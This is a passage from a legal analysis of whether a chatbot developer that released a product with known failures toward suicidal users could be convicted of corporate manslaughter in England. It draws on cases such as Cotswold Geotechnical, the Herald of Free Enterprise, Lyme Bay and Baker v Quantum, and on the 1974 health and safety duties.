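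The government accepted these recommendations in 2006. It was already reconsidering the senior manager test, so it agreed to drop the factors about what those managers knew. It also removed the profit factor and promised to raise the issue with the body that wrote sentencing guidelines. The final Act refers only to a "risk of death", as the committees had wanted.

This history does not suggest that a company's knowledge is irrelevant. The objection was mainly to making senior managers the focus of the offence, and the government never suggested that a company that knew about a danger was no worse than one that did not. A defendant would have a better argument that profit is irrelevant, because the committees did doubt its relevance to grossness. Even so, the company's motive would be hard to keep out of the example case, because jurors have to decide whether refusing a three-week delay was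 reasonable, and they can hardly do that without hearing why the company refused.

Keeping the dropped factors would have helped only some prosecutions of AI companies. Those factors also depended on a failure to comply with health and safety rules, although failing to follow official guidance would have been enough. If the HSE had published guidance on chatbots and a company had ignored it, jurors would have had to consider what senior managers knew. Without legislation or official guidance, jurors would have had to rely on a general provision much like the present section 8(4).

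### Cotswold Geotechnical

The first conviction under the 2007 Act, in *R v Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings* (2011), shows how section 8 can work when an industry has written rules. The company had eight employees and investigated ground conditions for builders. In September 2008 Alexander Wright, a 27-year-old geologist, was working in an unsupported pit more than three metres deep on a development plot near Stroud, in Gloucestershire. The managing director had left for the day, and Wright was alone in the pit when it collapsed and buried him up to his head. One of the plot's owners climbed in and cleared some soil so he could breathe, but more earth fell and killed Wright.

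A jury at Winchester Crown Court convicted the company in February 2011. The judge fined it £385,000, more than its annual turnover, and gave it ten years to pay. The Court of Appeal refused it permission to appeal. Prosecutors had also charged the managing director with gross negligence manslaughter, but he was too ill to stand trial.

Section 8 is easy to apply to the case. Two pieces of health and safety legislation were relevant. The 1974 Act required the company to protect its employees so far as was reasonably practicable, and the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007 more specifically required all practicable steps to stop an excavation from collapsing, including supports where necessary. The failure was serious because the pit had no supports, and it posed a high risk of death because a cubic metre of soil can weigh more than a tonne.

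There was also evidence about how the company usually worked. Prosecutors said it regularly sent junior employees into unsupported pits between two and three and a half metres deep. This was an accepted practice within the organisation and it broke health and safety legislation, so jurors could consider it under section 8(3)(a) without relying on section 8(4).

Prosecutors also relied on well-known industry guidance against entering unsupported pits deeper than 1.2 metres. If the guidance came from the HSE, it was health and safety guidance under section 8(5). If it came from a trade or professional body, jurors could still consider it under section 8(4). The guidance would have been damaging either way, because Wright's pit was about three times as deep as the limit.

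The prosecution might well have succeeded without that guidance. An engineer could have told the jury that deep, unsupported pits collapse, as one did in *Winterton*. But with the 1.2-metre limit, jurors could see how far the company had departed from safe practice without judging the stability of the soil themselves. Jurors in the example case would have no such figure to compare with the 12% failure rate.

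## Judging a firm when its industry has no settled practice

A defence lawyer in the example case could turn the lack of a recognised figure into an argument for acquittal:

1. A breach is gross only if the company's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it.
2. Nobody can say how far a company fell without a standard to measure from.
3. The standard for any company is the settled practice of its industry.
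4. AI developers have no settled practice for deciding when a chatbot is safe enough for suicidal users.
5. So nobody can show that a developer fell far below the standard, and its breach cannot be gross.

Grossness depends on distance from a standard, but a rough standard is often enough to judge it. People who disagree about whether the speed limit outside a school should be 20 or 30 miles per hour can still agree that a car doing 70 is going far too fast. AI developers may also have some settled practice. They could disagree about how many bad replies are tolerable and still agree that a company should count them before release.

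The test in the 2007 Act is what can reasonably be expected of a company. That may be more than companies usually do, which is why the Law Commission refused to make common practice conclusive. The main mistake is therefore to treat industry practice as the standard. If it were the standard, the first company to sell a dangerous new product would be safe from conviction until its competitors had copied the product and agreed on precautions, and an industry could protect itself indefinitely by never agreeing on any.

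Even so, a prosecution can fail for lack of evidence about what a careful firm would have done. This is partly why the prosecution over the Herald of Free Enterprise collapsed.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry left Zeebrugge, in Belgium, with her bow doors open. She capsized four minutes after passing the harbour's outer wall, and at least 188 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to shut the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer was responsible for making sure they were closed, but took this to mean checking that the assistant bosun was at the controls. Staying to watch would have taken less than three minutes, but loading officers felt pressure to leave the berth immediately. The company's standing orders did not mention closing the doors. Its ships had sailed with open doors before, and managers had not acted on reports of this.

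A judicial inquiry concluded that "the disease of sloppiness" had infected P&O European Ferries from top to bottom. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter. In October 1990 Mr Justice Turner directed the jury to acquit the company and the five most senior of them, mainly because the old "controlling mind" rule required a case against someone senior enough to embody the company, and there was too little evidence for one.

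That evidence was weak partly because of what witnesses said about the industry. Courts at the time thought that manslaughter required recklessness, which meant ignoring an obvious and serious risk or knowingly running it. Turner held that the risk had to be obvious to a prudent mariner. The Law Commission agreed, since people with no experience of shipping could not be expected to see the danger in such a complex system. The prosecution called current and former ships' masters from the company, who all testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Witnesses from other shipping lines described different precautions on some of their ships, but none said that P&O's system created an obvious and serious risk. Turner would not let jurors infer that the risk was obvious merely because the system was defective and the ship had sailed with her doors open.

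This gives the defence argument some support, but less than it first appears. The prosecution had evidence that other companies took more care, but no witness willing to testify that a prudent mariner would have seen the danger. The Law Commission thought the judge would probably have reached the same result under a test of gross negligence, and that the evidence suggested P&O's attitude was not unique in the industry. But it also thought a jury could probably have convicted P&O of the Commission's proposed offence of corporate killing, which did not require an obvious risk, because the company had failed to devise a safe system for operating its ferries.

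In a trial under the 2007 Act, the same evidence could help the prosecution. The witnesses from other lines would show that further precautions were practicable. The masters' evidence would suggest that nobody at P&O had thought about the danger, and jurors could count that failure against a company responsible for passengers' lives.

### The Lyme Bay canoeing deaths

On 22 March 1993 eight pupils and a teacher set out from Lyme Regis with two instructors to paddle two miles across Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Most of the school party had never sat in a canoe before that week, and their only practice had been a brief session in a swimming pool. One of the instructors had previously paddled a total of 400 metres, according to Viristar's *Paddling Incident in Lyme Bay Leads to UK Outdoor Safety Regulations*. While one instructor helped the teacher, who kept capsizing, the wind blew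 the rest of the group out to sea. Their activity centre's manager learned at 12.25 pm that they were missing but did not tell the coastguard until 3.07 pm, and four of the pupils died.

Nine months earlier, two former instructors, who had resigned after five weeks, had written to Peter Kite, the managing director of the company that owned the centre. *Fatal catalogue of 'simple errors'*, in Tes, reports that they told him to look carefully at his safety standards, or he might find himself "trying to explain why someone's son or daughter is not coming home". They complained that the centre provided no flares, tow-ropes or first-aid kits, and had too many children for each instructor.

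In December 1994 a jury convicted Kite and his company, OLL Ltd, of manslaughter by a majority of ten to one. The Independent's *Boss is jailed over canoe deaths* reports that the jurors could not agree on a verdict for the centre's manager. Kite was sentenced to three years in prison and the company was fined £60,000. According to the Law Gazette, OLL was the first company convicted of homicide in English legal history. The "controlling mind" rule caused no difficulty because Kite was plainly the directing mind of a one-man company.

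The government introduced licensing regulations for adventure activities only after the deaths. The trial judge, Mr Justice Ognall, said the danger was too obvious to leave safety to "the inadequate vagaries of self-regulation". But he did not think Kite had needed a regulation to know the trip was dangerous. Dore, in *Negligence that ended in deaths*, quotes him telling Kite that "common sense alone" demanded a clear ban on the trip. He also said Kite had received a "chillingly clear warning", according to Kayarchy, an online handbook for sea kayakers. These remarks are the judge's view of the evidence, and the jurors may have reasoned differently.

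Some standards did exist at the time of Lyme Bay, however. Canoeing had a national governing body, the British Canoe Union. Dore (1994) reports in *Tragedy mystified sea expert* that its director of coaching had taught the sport at sea for 11 years and knew it was safe if handled well. As an employer, Kite's company also had a general duty under the 1974 Act to protect members of the public. The case therefore shows that a jury can convict without detailed rules for the defendant's industry, but not how a jury would decide if nobody knew how to carry out the activity safely.

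In a later water sports case, a paddleboarding company director named Lloyd went to prison for gross negligence manslaughter after taking inexperienced paddlers over a weir. Burges Salmon's *Former company director jailed for gross negligence manslaughter* notes that the HSE pointed to guidance and training from the governing bodies for paddleboarding, canoeing and kite surfing.

P&O's managers had received reports of earlier incidents, so OLL's warning does not by itself explain why OLL was found guilty and P&O was not. In the P&O case, the prosecution had to tie the failure to one senior person and prove that the danger was obvious to people who understood ships. In Lyme Bay, the warning letter had gone directly to the man who ran OLL, and most people can see the danger of taking beginners out to sea with poorly qualified instructors.

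The example case partly resembles both. Anyone can see the danger of encouraging a suicidal person's plan, but few jurors would guess that a chatbot's safeguards work less well in long conversations. The jury would learn this from the company's test results, which would also show that the company knew about it.

### When common practice protects a firm

Civil courts have dealt with changing safety standards in claims by workers against their employers. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the claim concerned a worker whose clothes had been soaked in mineral oil every day and who died of cancer. Mr Justice Swanwick's account of what the law expects of a reasonable and prudent employer became the standard one. All the parties accepted it when the UK Supreme Court decided *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011). It includes these rules:

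- An employer may follow a recognised and general practice that others have followed for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad.
- Where knowledge is developing, the employer must keep reasonably up to date and not be too slow to apply what it learns.
- An employer that knows more than average about the risks may have to take more than the average precautions.
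- The employer must weigh the likelihood and consequences of injury against the effectiveness, expense and inconvenience of precautions.

Following common practice can help protect a company only if that practice has a record of safe use, and a company that releases a new kind of product has no such record to rely on. If AI developers have no settled practice, the prosecution lacks a convenient benchmark, but the company also can't argue that it did what careful firms had long done safely.

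Mr Justice Mustill developed these rules in *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers (North Shields) Ltd* (1984), a case about workers whose hearing had been damaged by noise. The practice of leaving workers unprotected had never been "without mishap", but even the claimants did not suggest that it was clearly bad before the mid-1930s. Mustill recognised that an employer is not liable for a risk that people at the time regard as an inescapable feature of the industry. Better knowledge or technology, or a change in social attitudes, can turn such a risk into one that employers must guard against.

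Mustill also explained that a firm cannot excuse itself by proving that its competitors were just as negligent. But industry practice influences the standard, and courts should be slow to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow". The same approach applies when a firm is accused of failing to look for a danger that was not obvious.

A chatbot developer might argue that some bad replies are unavoidable with this technology. That would be a reasonable defence of the 1% failure rate in short conversations if nobody knew how to reduce it further, but not of the 12% rate in long conversations, because the company could have fixed that problem in three weeks.

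*Baker* shows how strongly an official code can protect an employer. Mrs Baker spent 18 years in a knitting factory in noise of about 85 decibels. A 1972 government Code of Practice set a limit of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Because each increase of three decibels doubles the sound energy, the noise carried only about a third of the energy that the Code allowed, but it still slightly damaged her hearing. The Code warned that its limits would not remove all risk, but the trial judge held that average employers could rely on it until the late 1980s. By then a European directive had led the government to consult on new rules.

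The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision by three votes to two, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) reports. Lord Dyson said that following a code would not always be a defence. A court might reject the defence if heavy lobbying had weakened the code, if workers, employers and legislators had been apathetic, or if the code had fallen behind the science. He found no such problem with the 1972 Code, which an expert committee had prepared carefully. *Baker* would therefore help a chatbot developer that had followed a code of similar quality much more than one that had relied on its own judgment.

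### When greater knowledge raises the standard

*Baker* also concerned companies that knew more than most. The trial judge found that by early 1983 Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, two large clothing businesses, understood that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing. A Pretty Polly memorandum of December 1982 put the risk of damage after 40 years at 10% for 85 decibels and 21% for 90 decibels. The judge would have held both businesses liable from the start of 1985, several years earlier than the average employer. Neither had to pay damages in the test cases, because none of their workers proved that noise in those jobs had damaged their hearing. The judge admitted that it was unattractive to treat firms with safety departments more harshly than those that "wallow in relative ignorance", but he thought this followed from a test based on what each employer understood.

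The UK Supreme Court was divided on this point. Lord Mance thought that Courtaulds and Pretty Polly had discovered no new facts. They had read the same published material as everyone else and formed a stricter view of it, so holding them liable would punish them for starting to act alone and not doing enough. Lord Dyson thought it was enough that they had realised the official limit was no longer acceptable. Lord Mance's view did not win a majority, and the trial judge's finding stood.

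The company in the example case would probably be held to a higher standard on either view. Lord Mance accepted that more could be expected of an employer whose extra resources or diligence had produced relevant new knowledge, and the company's tests had revealed facts about its own chatbot. His reasoning would help a developer more if it had run no such tests and its safety team had recommended stricter limits after reading the same public research as its competitors.

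The civil courts also allow employers some time to act on what they learn. In *Baker* the trial judge allowed about two years to introduce hearing protection. The Court of Appeal thought six to nine months was enough, but the Supreme Court restored the longer period. A chatbot developer could likewise ask for time to fix a fault it discovered in a product already in use. The example company has a weaker case, because it found the fault before release and needed only three weeks to fix it.

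### When a whole profession can be negligent

Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, even if other doctors disagree. A chatbot developer might similarly argue that respectable engineers would have released the product too. This could be a strong defence in a young industry, where opinions differ widely and the company would need the support of only one responsible group.

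The House of Lords considered the limits of this protection in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital twice had serious difficulty breathing, and the doctor responsible did not come. He then had a cardiac arrest, which caused severe brain damage, and he later died. The health authority admitted that the doctor should have come or sent a deputy. But she testified that, even if she had come, she would not have inserted the breathing tube that would have prevented the cardiac arrest. The remaining question was whether a competent doctor could reasonably have made that choice. Five experts for the family testified that any competent doctor would have inserted the tube, while three for the health authority disagreed.

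The family lost. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a court could reject expert opinion only if it "cannot be logically supported at all", and he expected this to happen very rarely. Inserting the tube was invasive and carried its own risks, so there were reasons not to do it. *The Bolam Test Lives On* (1998), a comment in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, criticises the decision for leaving judges too little power to choose between medical experts.

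Courts have nevertheless found professionals negligent for following an accepted practice. In *Hucks v Cole* (1968), a doctor knew that a patient's infected skin contained organisms that could cause blood poisoning, but did not give her penicillin. Several distinguished doctors testified that they would have done the same, but the Court of Appeal upheld the finding of negligence. Lord Justice Sachs said that when a gap in professional practice means that people knowingly take risks of grave danger, a court must examine that gap anxiously, however small the risk, particularly if the risk is easy and cheap to avoid.

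An AI company that relied on other engineers' opinion would therefore have to explain the reasons for it. The engineers might reasonably prefer one filter to another, because a stricter filter could also block conversations that help people. But they would find it harder to defend releasing a product with a known and dangerous fault to save three weeks, and evidence that other companies did the same would not be a reason for doing it.

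### Why a criminal jury is not bound by these cases

The civil cases matter because the 2007 Act takes its duty of care from the law of negligence. If a company took the care that negligence law required, it did not breach its duty and cannot be guilty of corporate manslaughter. A firm that had followed a sound official code, as the average employers in *Baker* did, could cite that case to argue that it committed no breach at all.

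The prosecution cannot use civil rulings like *Baker* in the same way to prove a gross breach. A civil judge decides whether a claimant has shown negligence on the balance of probabilities. A criminal jury has to be sure that the conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected, so an employer could lose a case like *Baker* and its conduct could still fall well short of manslaughter.

Decisions on the facts of earlier cases do not bind jurors either. The Law Commission used many employers' liability cases to illustrate its proposed corporate offence, but stressed that none would be an authority in a later trial with similar facts. A judge could draw on *Stokes* when explaining reasonable care to a jury, but could not direct them that a 12% failure rate was gross because a judge had once held an employer liable for a comparable risk.

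### What can replace an industry norm

Without a settled practice, jurors can still ask how foreseeable the harm was, how serious it would be, what the company knew, and what it would have cost to reduce the danger, none of which depends on what competitors did. The more serious the possible harm, the more care is reasonable, even when the harm is unlikely. In *Speed v Thomas Swift* (1943), dock employers had followed their normal system for loading a ship, but the Court of Appeal found them negligent because this ship was more dangerous and needed extra precautions. By analogy, a chatbot that is safe enough for most users might need further safeguards for those discussing suicide.

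A court can fault an employer for omitting a precaution that no industry rule requires. In *General Cleaning Contractors v Christmas* (1953), a window closed on a window cleaner's hand and he fell. The evidence was too weak to show that his employer should have fitted hooks for safety belts or made him use a ladder. But the House of Lords held that the employer should have dealt with an obvious danger, for example by telling its workers to test windows first or giving them wedges to hold the windows open, rather than leaving precautions to the workers' own initiative. A chatbot company might likewise be at fault for failing to use a simple safeguard, even if experts disagreed about more ambitious ones.

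Jurors can also compare a company's methods with those of older safety fields. Three methods from the cases above would transfer easily to chatbots:

- **Measure the danger, then reduce it at source.** The 1972 noise Code expected employers to measure noise, to quieten the machinery if it was too loud, and to provide ear protectors if that was not practicable. A chatbot developer could measure the failure rate, retrain the model, and use filters or a helpline where retraining was not enough.
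- **Plan for mistakes.** The Law Commission thought a company was at fault if it organised its work as if its employees never made errors. A developer knows that its model will sometimes give bad replies, and can add a separate safeguard to catch them.
- **Act on warnings.** P&O had reports of ships sailing with open doors, and Kite had a letter. A developer could require a senior manager to respond in writing to serious test failures before release.

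An expert could explain these methods to a jury without claiming that every AI company used them. The defence could reply that a chatbot differs from a factory machine, and that a method may work less well when the same message can produce different replies. That would justify adapting the method, but not ignoring a danger the company had already measured.

Jurors may judge the company unfairly because they know that someone died. The Chamber of Shipping warned the Law Commission that jurors would be strongly tempted to conclude that the company should have been aware of the risk. Dated records reduce the problem by showing what the company knew when it made the decision. They are less useful if the prosecution's case is that the company never investigated, since jurors would then have to imagine what a reasonable investigation would have found.

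None of this gives jurors an acceptable failure rate. In *Baker*, Lord Mance pointed out that the noise statistics showed no natural dividing line. For 60-year-olds who had spent 40 years in the noise, the proportion with impaired hearing rose by 6 percentage points at 86 decibels, 5 at 85 and 4 at 84. Someone still had to decide how much of that risk employers could accept.

The defence argument has some force here, because a jury would have little basis for finding a gross breach if experts disagreed about whether a company's failure rate was low enough. But jurors in the example case could convict without deciding what failure rate would be acceptable.

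## Whether general health and safety law covers AI products

The jury's task would be easier if the company had broken a safety law, even one that did not specify a failure rate. Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to conduct its business (its "undertaking") so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose people it does not employ to health or safety risks. If this duty covers chatbots that people use at home, the company in the example case probably breached it. Section 8 of the 2007 Act would then require jurors to consider how serious the breach was.

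Regulation 3 of the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 also requires an employer to make a suitable and sufficient assessment of the risks its business creates for workers and outsiders. The employer must review the assessment after any significant change, which for a chatbot developer could mean every time it retrains the model. The duty can apply outside factories. *C-T Aviation Solutions Ltd v Regina* (Court of Appeal, 2015) records that a jury convicted the operator of Luton Airport of breaching regulation 3, and section 3 of the 1974 Act, after a lorry killed a 79-year-old passenger on a pedestrian crossing.

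These duties set goals and leave employers to work out how to meet them. Unlike a rule that pits deeper than 1.2 metres need supports, a duty not to expose people to risk could apply to a chatbot developer. HSE says in its statement on AI that goal-setting law is applicable "regardless of the technology being used".

### What counts as a risk

In *R v Chargot* (2008), a man died while driving a dumper truck on a construction site. Nobody established the precise cause, according to Casemine's summary of *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*. The House of Lords rejected the defendants' argument that the prosecution should have to identify what they had done wrong. Lord Hope said that section 3, and the matching duty to employees in section 2, "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent". The prosecution only has to prove that the employer did not achieve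 it.

Lord Hope limited this by saying that the law is concerned with material risks, not trivial or fanciful ones. His example was *Regina v Porter* (2008), in which a headmaster appealed against his conviction over a pupil who died after falling from playground steps. The steps were well built, and the playgrounds were full of places to jump from, but no child had had an accident at any of them. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because there was no evidence that the school had exposed the boy to a real risk. The court gave no formula for separating real risks from fanciful ones. New Law Journal's *Tort* (2008) summarises the decision as leaving juries to weigh several factors, none of them decisive.

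The most useful case for an industry without standards is *R v EGS Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2009). EGS had fitted the electric motors and controls to a pair of heavy steel gates outside a block of flats. A nine-year-old boy leaned through a 16-centimetre gap beside the gates, pressed the exit button on the back of the pillar, and died when the opening gate crushed him. A manager from the largest supplier of such equipment testified that putting the button there was common practice. HSE's own specialist agreed that no standard prohibited it. The trial judge ruled that there was no case to answer, partly because he did not think EGS should have foreseen the risk.

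The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in *EGS* and allowed the prosecution to continue. It held that the prosecution had to prove only that the risk was more than trivial or fanciful, not that a reasonable company would have appreciated it. EGS had a case to answer because a child could reach the button from outside. The court also doubted whether the common practice extended to gates with such a large gap. A chatbot developer could face the same problem if it copied safeguards that worked in short conversations and relied on them in long ones.

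Two years later, in *R v Tangerine Confectionery* (2011), the Court of Appeal gave foreseeability a larger role. A worker at a sweet factory had died when a machine restarted while he was clearing a blockage. The company argued that it could not have foreseen that he would enter the machine without isolating it. The In-House Lawyer's *The future is bright, the future is Tangerine* quotes Lord Justice Hughes as saying that the foreseeability of danger helps to show whether a risk exists, but that the prosecution need not prove that the particular accident was foreseeable. Employers have a duty "to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". The weakness of safeguards in long conversations is a good example, because developers have to test for it to find it.

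The company in the example case could not call the risk fanciful, because it had measured that risk in its own tests. *Porter* would help a developer more if it had tested extensively and found nothing, and its chatbot then gave one bad reply in several million conversations.

In *Tangerine*, the court also confirmed that the prosecution does not have to prove that the offence caused an injury, which is a major difference from manslaughter. Wood Treatment was not convicted of manslaughter because the prosecution could not prove causation, but it admitted a health and safety offence. In the example case, a jury unsure whether the user would have died anyway could convict the company under section 3 for exposing its users to the risk.

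### The burden of proof

Once the prosecution has proved a material risk, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the employer to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The House of Lords accepted in *Chargot* that placing this burden on the employer was compatible with the presumption of innocence.

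Veal's *Controlled risks* quotes the *Tangerine* court's list of the main factors in reasonable practicability: the degree of foreseeable risk, how grave the injury would be, and the implications of the suggested precautions. The example company would therefore have to show that a three-week delay was grossly disproportionate to the danger and explain why it could not have restarted long conversations or passed those users to a helpline in the meantime, which would be very hard.

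The reverse burden does not apply to corporate manslaughter. Section 40 covers only offences under "the relevant statutory provisions", which include the main part of the 1974 Act and the regulations made under it, but not the 2007 Act. The offence must also consist of failing to do what was practicable or reasonably practicable, whereas corporate manslaughter consists of causing a death by a gross breach of a duty of care. The ordinary rule therefore applies, and the prosecution must make the jury sure of every element.

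Awkwardly, this means that when a company faces both charges in one trial, the same jurors could properly convict it of one and acquit it of the other. Suppose they think it 60% likely that the company could reasonably have waited three weeks. They must convict it of the health and safety offence, because it has not proved that waiting was impracticable. But 60% is far short of being sure, so they could not treat the failure to wait as a proven fault when considering manslaughter.

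Section 8 requires jurors in a manslaughter trial to consider whether the company failed to comply with health and safety legislation. A prosecutor might argue that section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the company to prove that it complied. The better view is that section 40 does not apply, because it governs proceedings for offences under the 1974 Act, and corporate manslaughter is not one of them. Otherwise, a company could be convicted of manslaughter partly because it could not prove that it had complied. A judge should therefore tell jurors to treat the failure as established only if the prosecution has proved it, even if they have already convicted the company on the lesser health and safety charge.

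### Whether a chatbot in someone's home is part of an "undertaking"

All of this assumes that section 3 applies to a chatbot that someone uses at home. The prosecution's argument starts with the broad word "undertaking", which HSE explains as "enterprise" or "business", and running a chatbot is the company's business. In *Regina v Associated Octel Ltd* (1996), the House of Lords treated the limits of an undertaking as a question of fact for the jury. It held that even an independent contractor's work at Octel's site could be part of Octel's undertaking.

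The danger can also arise in the victim's home. *R v Nelson Group Services (Maintenance) Ltd* concerned gas fitters who had left household appliances in a dangerous condition. Both sides accepted that the occupiers had been at risk, but they disagreed about whether a fitter's negligence was the employer's own conduct and whether the employer could still show that it had done everything reasonably practicable. A chatbot developer can change its product's replies the same day, so it has much more control over its product than a gas company has over a boiler once the fitter has left.

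The developer might say that the danger came from the user's own distress. A waste company argued similarly in *Veolia*, which the Court of Appeal heard with *Tangerine*. A lorry had hit the company's van on a main road while its crew were picking litter, killing a worker. The company blamed bad driving by a member of the public, but the court held that the risk came from the company's activity because it had put its workers beside the traffic. The comparison is imperfect, since a chatbot company does not make its users suicidal, but its chatbot could increase an existing danger by encouraging a user's plan.

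The defence also has some good arguments. One is that the 1974 Act aims to protect outsiders from risks connected with the activities of people at work, and none of the developer's staff may be working on a chatbot when it replies to someone at three in the morning. However, the same argument would excuse a factory that leaked gas overnight while nobody was working. The employees who trained and tested the model, and decided to release it, were at work when they did so.

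A better defence argument comes from section 6 of the 1974 Act, which places duties on those who make and supply products. It covers only articles for use at work, with a few exceptions such as fairground equipment. The defence could say that Parliament would hardly have written that limit if section 3 already covered everything sold to the public. The prosecution could reply that the two sections impose different kinds of duty. Lord Hope pointed out in *Chargot* that sections 4 to 6 require particular measures, while section 3 prescribes a result.

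The defence could also argue that if section 3 covers chatbots, it would also cover publishers and film companies, which send words and pictures into people's homes, some of which could affect a suicidal person. A novelist's publisher might then have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to cut a chapter. Courts would be reluctant to accept that, particularly as the Human Rights Act 1998 protects freedom of expression. But a chatbot composes its reply for one person, who may just have described a plan to die, whereas a novel is the same for every reader.

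The prosecution probably has the better case where the company runs the chatbot itself, because the service is plainly its business and it has continuing control. The argument is weaker for a model that users download and run on their own computers, because the developer controls neither the activity nor the place where it happens. HSE says such control is very important, though not always decisive.

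A foreign company would have another defence. The 2007 Act can apply to a decision made in California if the fatal harm happened in the UK, but the 1974 Act has no similar rule. A company that built and ran its chatbot entirely abroad could argue that it conducted no undertaking in Great Britain. The prosecution would answer that a service with 2 million users in the UK is a business conducted here. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

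### HSE's approach to consumers, AI and suicide

Even if section 3 covers chatbots, HSE is unlikely to enforce it against their developers. In an October 1975 letter, the Secretary of State told the Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, that the Commission was not responsible for the safety of products sold to the public. HSE still cites this letter in its enforcement policy and gives consumer safety a lower priority where another regulator is responsible. It generally investigates injuries to the public only if there are signs that a breach of section 3 was the probable cause or a significant factor. Even then, it looks for a high level of risk or a need to act in the interests of justice.

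This policy does not change the meaning of section 3 or bind a jury, but it helps a company argue that it lacked fair warning. A lawyer advising the company before release could have told it that HSE, the main safety regulator, had declined responsibility for consumer products for 50 years. That would be a reasonable excuse for not knowing that section 3 applied, but a poor one for ignoring the test results. HSE's reason for not investigating is also weaker for software, because it does not ordinarily investigate consumer goods where Part II of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 provides an adequate penalty, and it is doubtful whether that law covers a chatbot.

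HSE's work on AI is mostly about workplaces. In its statement on AI, which includes plans for 2026/27, HSE says it regulates AI that affects safety in the workplaces it oversees, and AI in machinery and products for use at work. It also mentions AI that affects its role "to protect people and places", which is broad enough to include the public, but it gives no example involving a consumer chatbot. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes an HSE review that grouped about 250 uses of AI into maintenance, safety management, equipment control and worker monitoring.

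The statement does outline a benchmark. Employers must assess the risk from any use of AI that affects workplace health and safety, and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also plans to publish new guidance on how health and safety regulation applies to AI. Guidance written for warehouse robots would be little use to jurors in a case about suicidal users, though it might help to show that assessing AI before using it was ordinary good practice.

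Suicide is a further obstacle in practice. Employers must report certain deaths and injuries to HSE under rules known as RIDDOR, but HSE's *Suicide prevention* explains that suicides in the workplace are not reportable because the rules cover only deaths from workplace accidents. HSE told Hazards in 2019 that "acts of deliberate harm" are not accidents. Greater Manchester Hazards Centre's *We want HSE to make work related suicide. RIDDOR reportable* (2026) says that HSE considered making suicide reportable in 2026 but did not propose it in its consultation on RIDDOR. Trade unionists, MPs, bereaved relatives and others objected in an *Open Letter HSE* (2026), which estimates that 600 suicides a year in the UK are work-related.

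The reporting rules do not determine what section 3 covers. HSE advises employers to manage suicide as a risk and to restrict access to dangerous items. Pinsent Masons reports that HSE has also said it may investigate a suicide in "appropriate cases". An HSE spokesperson told the British Safety Council's magazine (*Teaching union calls for HSE to include suicides in work-related deaths figures*) that a coroner can refer a case if there is a continuing risk to others. A suicide involving a chatbot could meet that condition, because other suicidal users might be receiving similar replies.

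Courts have applied health and safety law to suicides. The patient in the North East London NHS Foundation Trust case took her own life, and the jury convicted the trust of the health and safety offence. In 2021 a court fined an NHS trust in Essex £1.5 million for failing to manage hazards that suicidal patients could use to harm themselves. These cases show that a suicide can result from a breach of section 3. They give less guidance on how much a chatbot company must do, because hospitals take charge of their patients and control the wards they live in.

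### Automated vehicles and medical software

Parliament has given juries more to judge a company against when the product is a self-driving car. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows a minister to authorise vehicles that can travel safely and legally without a human in control. The government must write safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company that seeks authorisation can commit an offence by withholding safety information or giving false information about safety, and a more serious offence applies if this leads to a death or serious injury. The scheme is not yet fully in force. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

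The benchmark for automated vehicles is close to the dangerous driving test, which is where the "far below" wording came from. Suppose careful drivers have one serious crash in a given number of miles, and a company releases software that its own tests show will have ten. Jurors could see how far the software fell short. They would still have to judge the company's decisions, since a vehicle can be safer than people on average and still have a fault that its maker should have fixed. Chatbots have no equally simple comparison, because a suicidal user might otherwise have talked to a trained counsellor, an untrained friend or nobody.

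Medical software is subject to more detailed rules. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software whose manufacturer intends it to diagnose, monitor or treat illness, among other purposes. The manufacturer must design out risks as far as possible, protect users against those that remain, and show that the benefits to patients outweigh them. An independent body must check the evidence for riskier devices before they go on sale. A company that sold a chatbot as a treatment for depression would probably have to meet these requirements. If it released the chatbot with a known 12% failure rate and no evidence that the benefits justified that rate, the prosecution could point to specific steps the company had skipped.

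Whether software is a medical device depends on the purpose its maker states in labels, instructions and advertising. The developer of a general chatbot can avoid the medical device rules by making no medical claims, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. Jurors could still hear about those rules as an example of careful practice. The defence could fairly answer that Parliament imposed them only on products sold for medical purposes, and that a general chatbot could not meet a requirement to prove clinical benefit.

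### Whether product rules are health and safety legislation

These rules would have the most influence in a manslaughter trial if they counted as health and safety legislation under the 2007 Act. Medical device rules probably count, because they exist largely to protect patients from dangerous products. The Automated Vehicles Act probably does too, at least in its provisions on vehicle safety. It also deals with matters such as insurance and marketing, but that would probably not exclude it on the government's broad reading of the definition.

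*EGS* gives this broad reading some indirect support. Besides the section 3 charge, EGS faced two charges under regulations on the supply of machinery, which are product rules. The Court of Appeal described all the charges as alleging breaches of "Health and Safety legislation". The court was not interpreting the 2007 Act, so this is only evidence of how lawyers use the phrase.

The classification also affects which regulators' guidance counts under section 8. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces the medical device rules. If those rules are health and safety legislation, its guidance on software can be health and safety guidance, as HSE's can. The same would be true of guidance from the Office for Product Safety and Standards on the consumer product rules it enforces.

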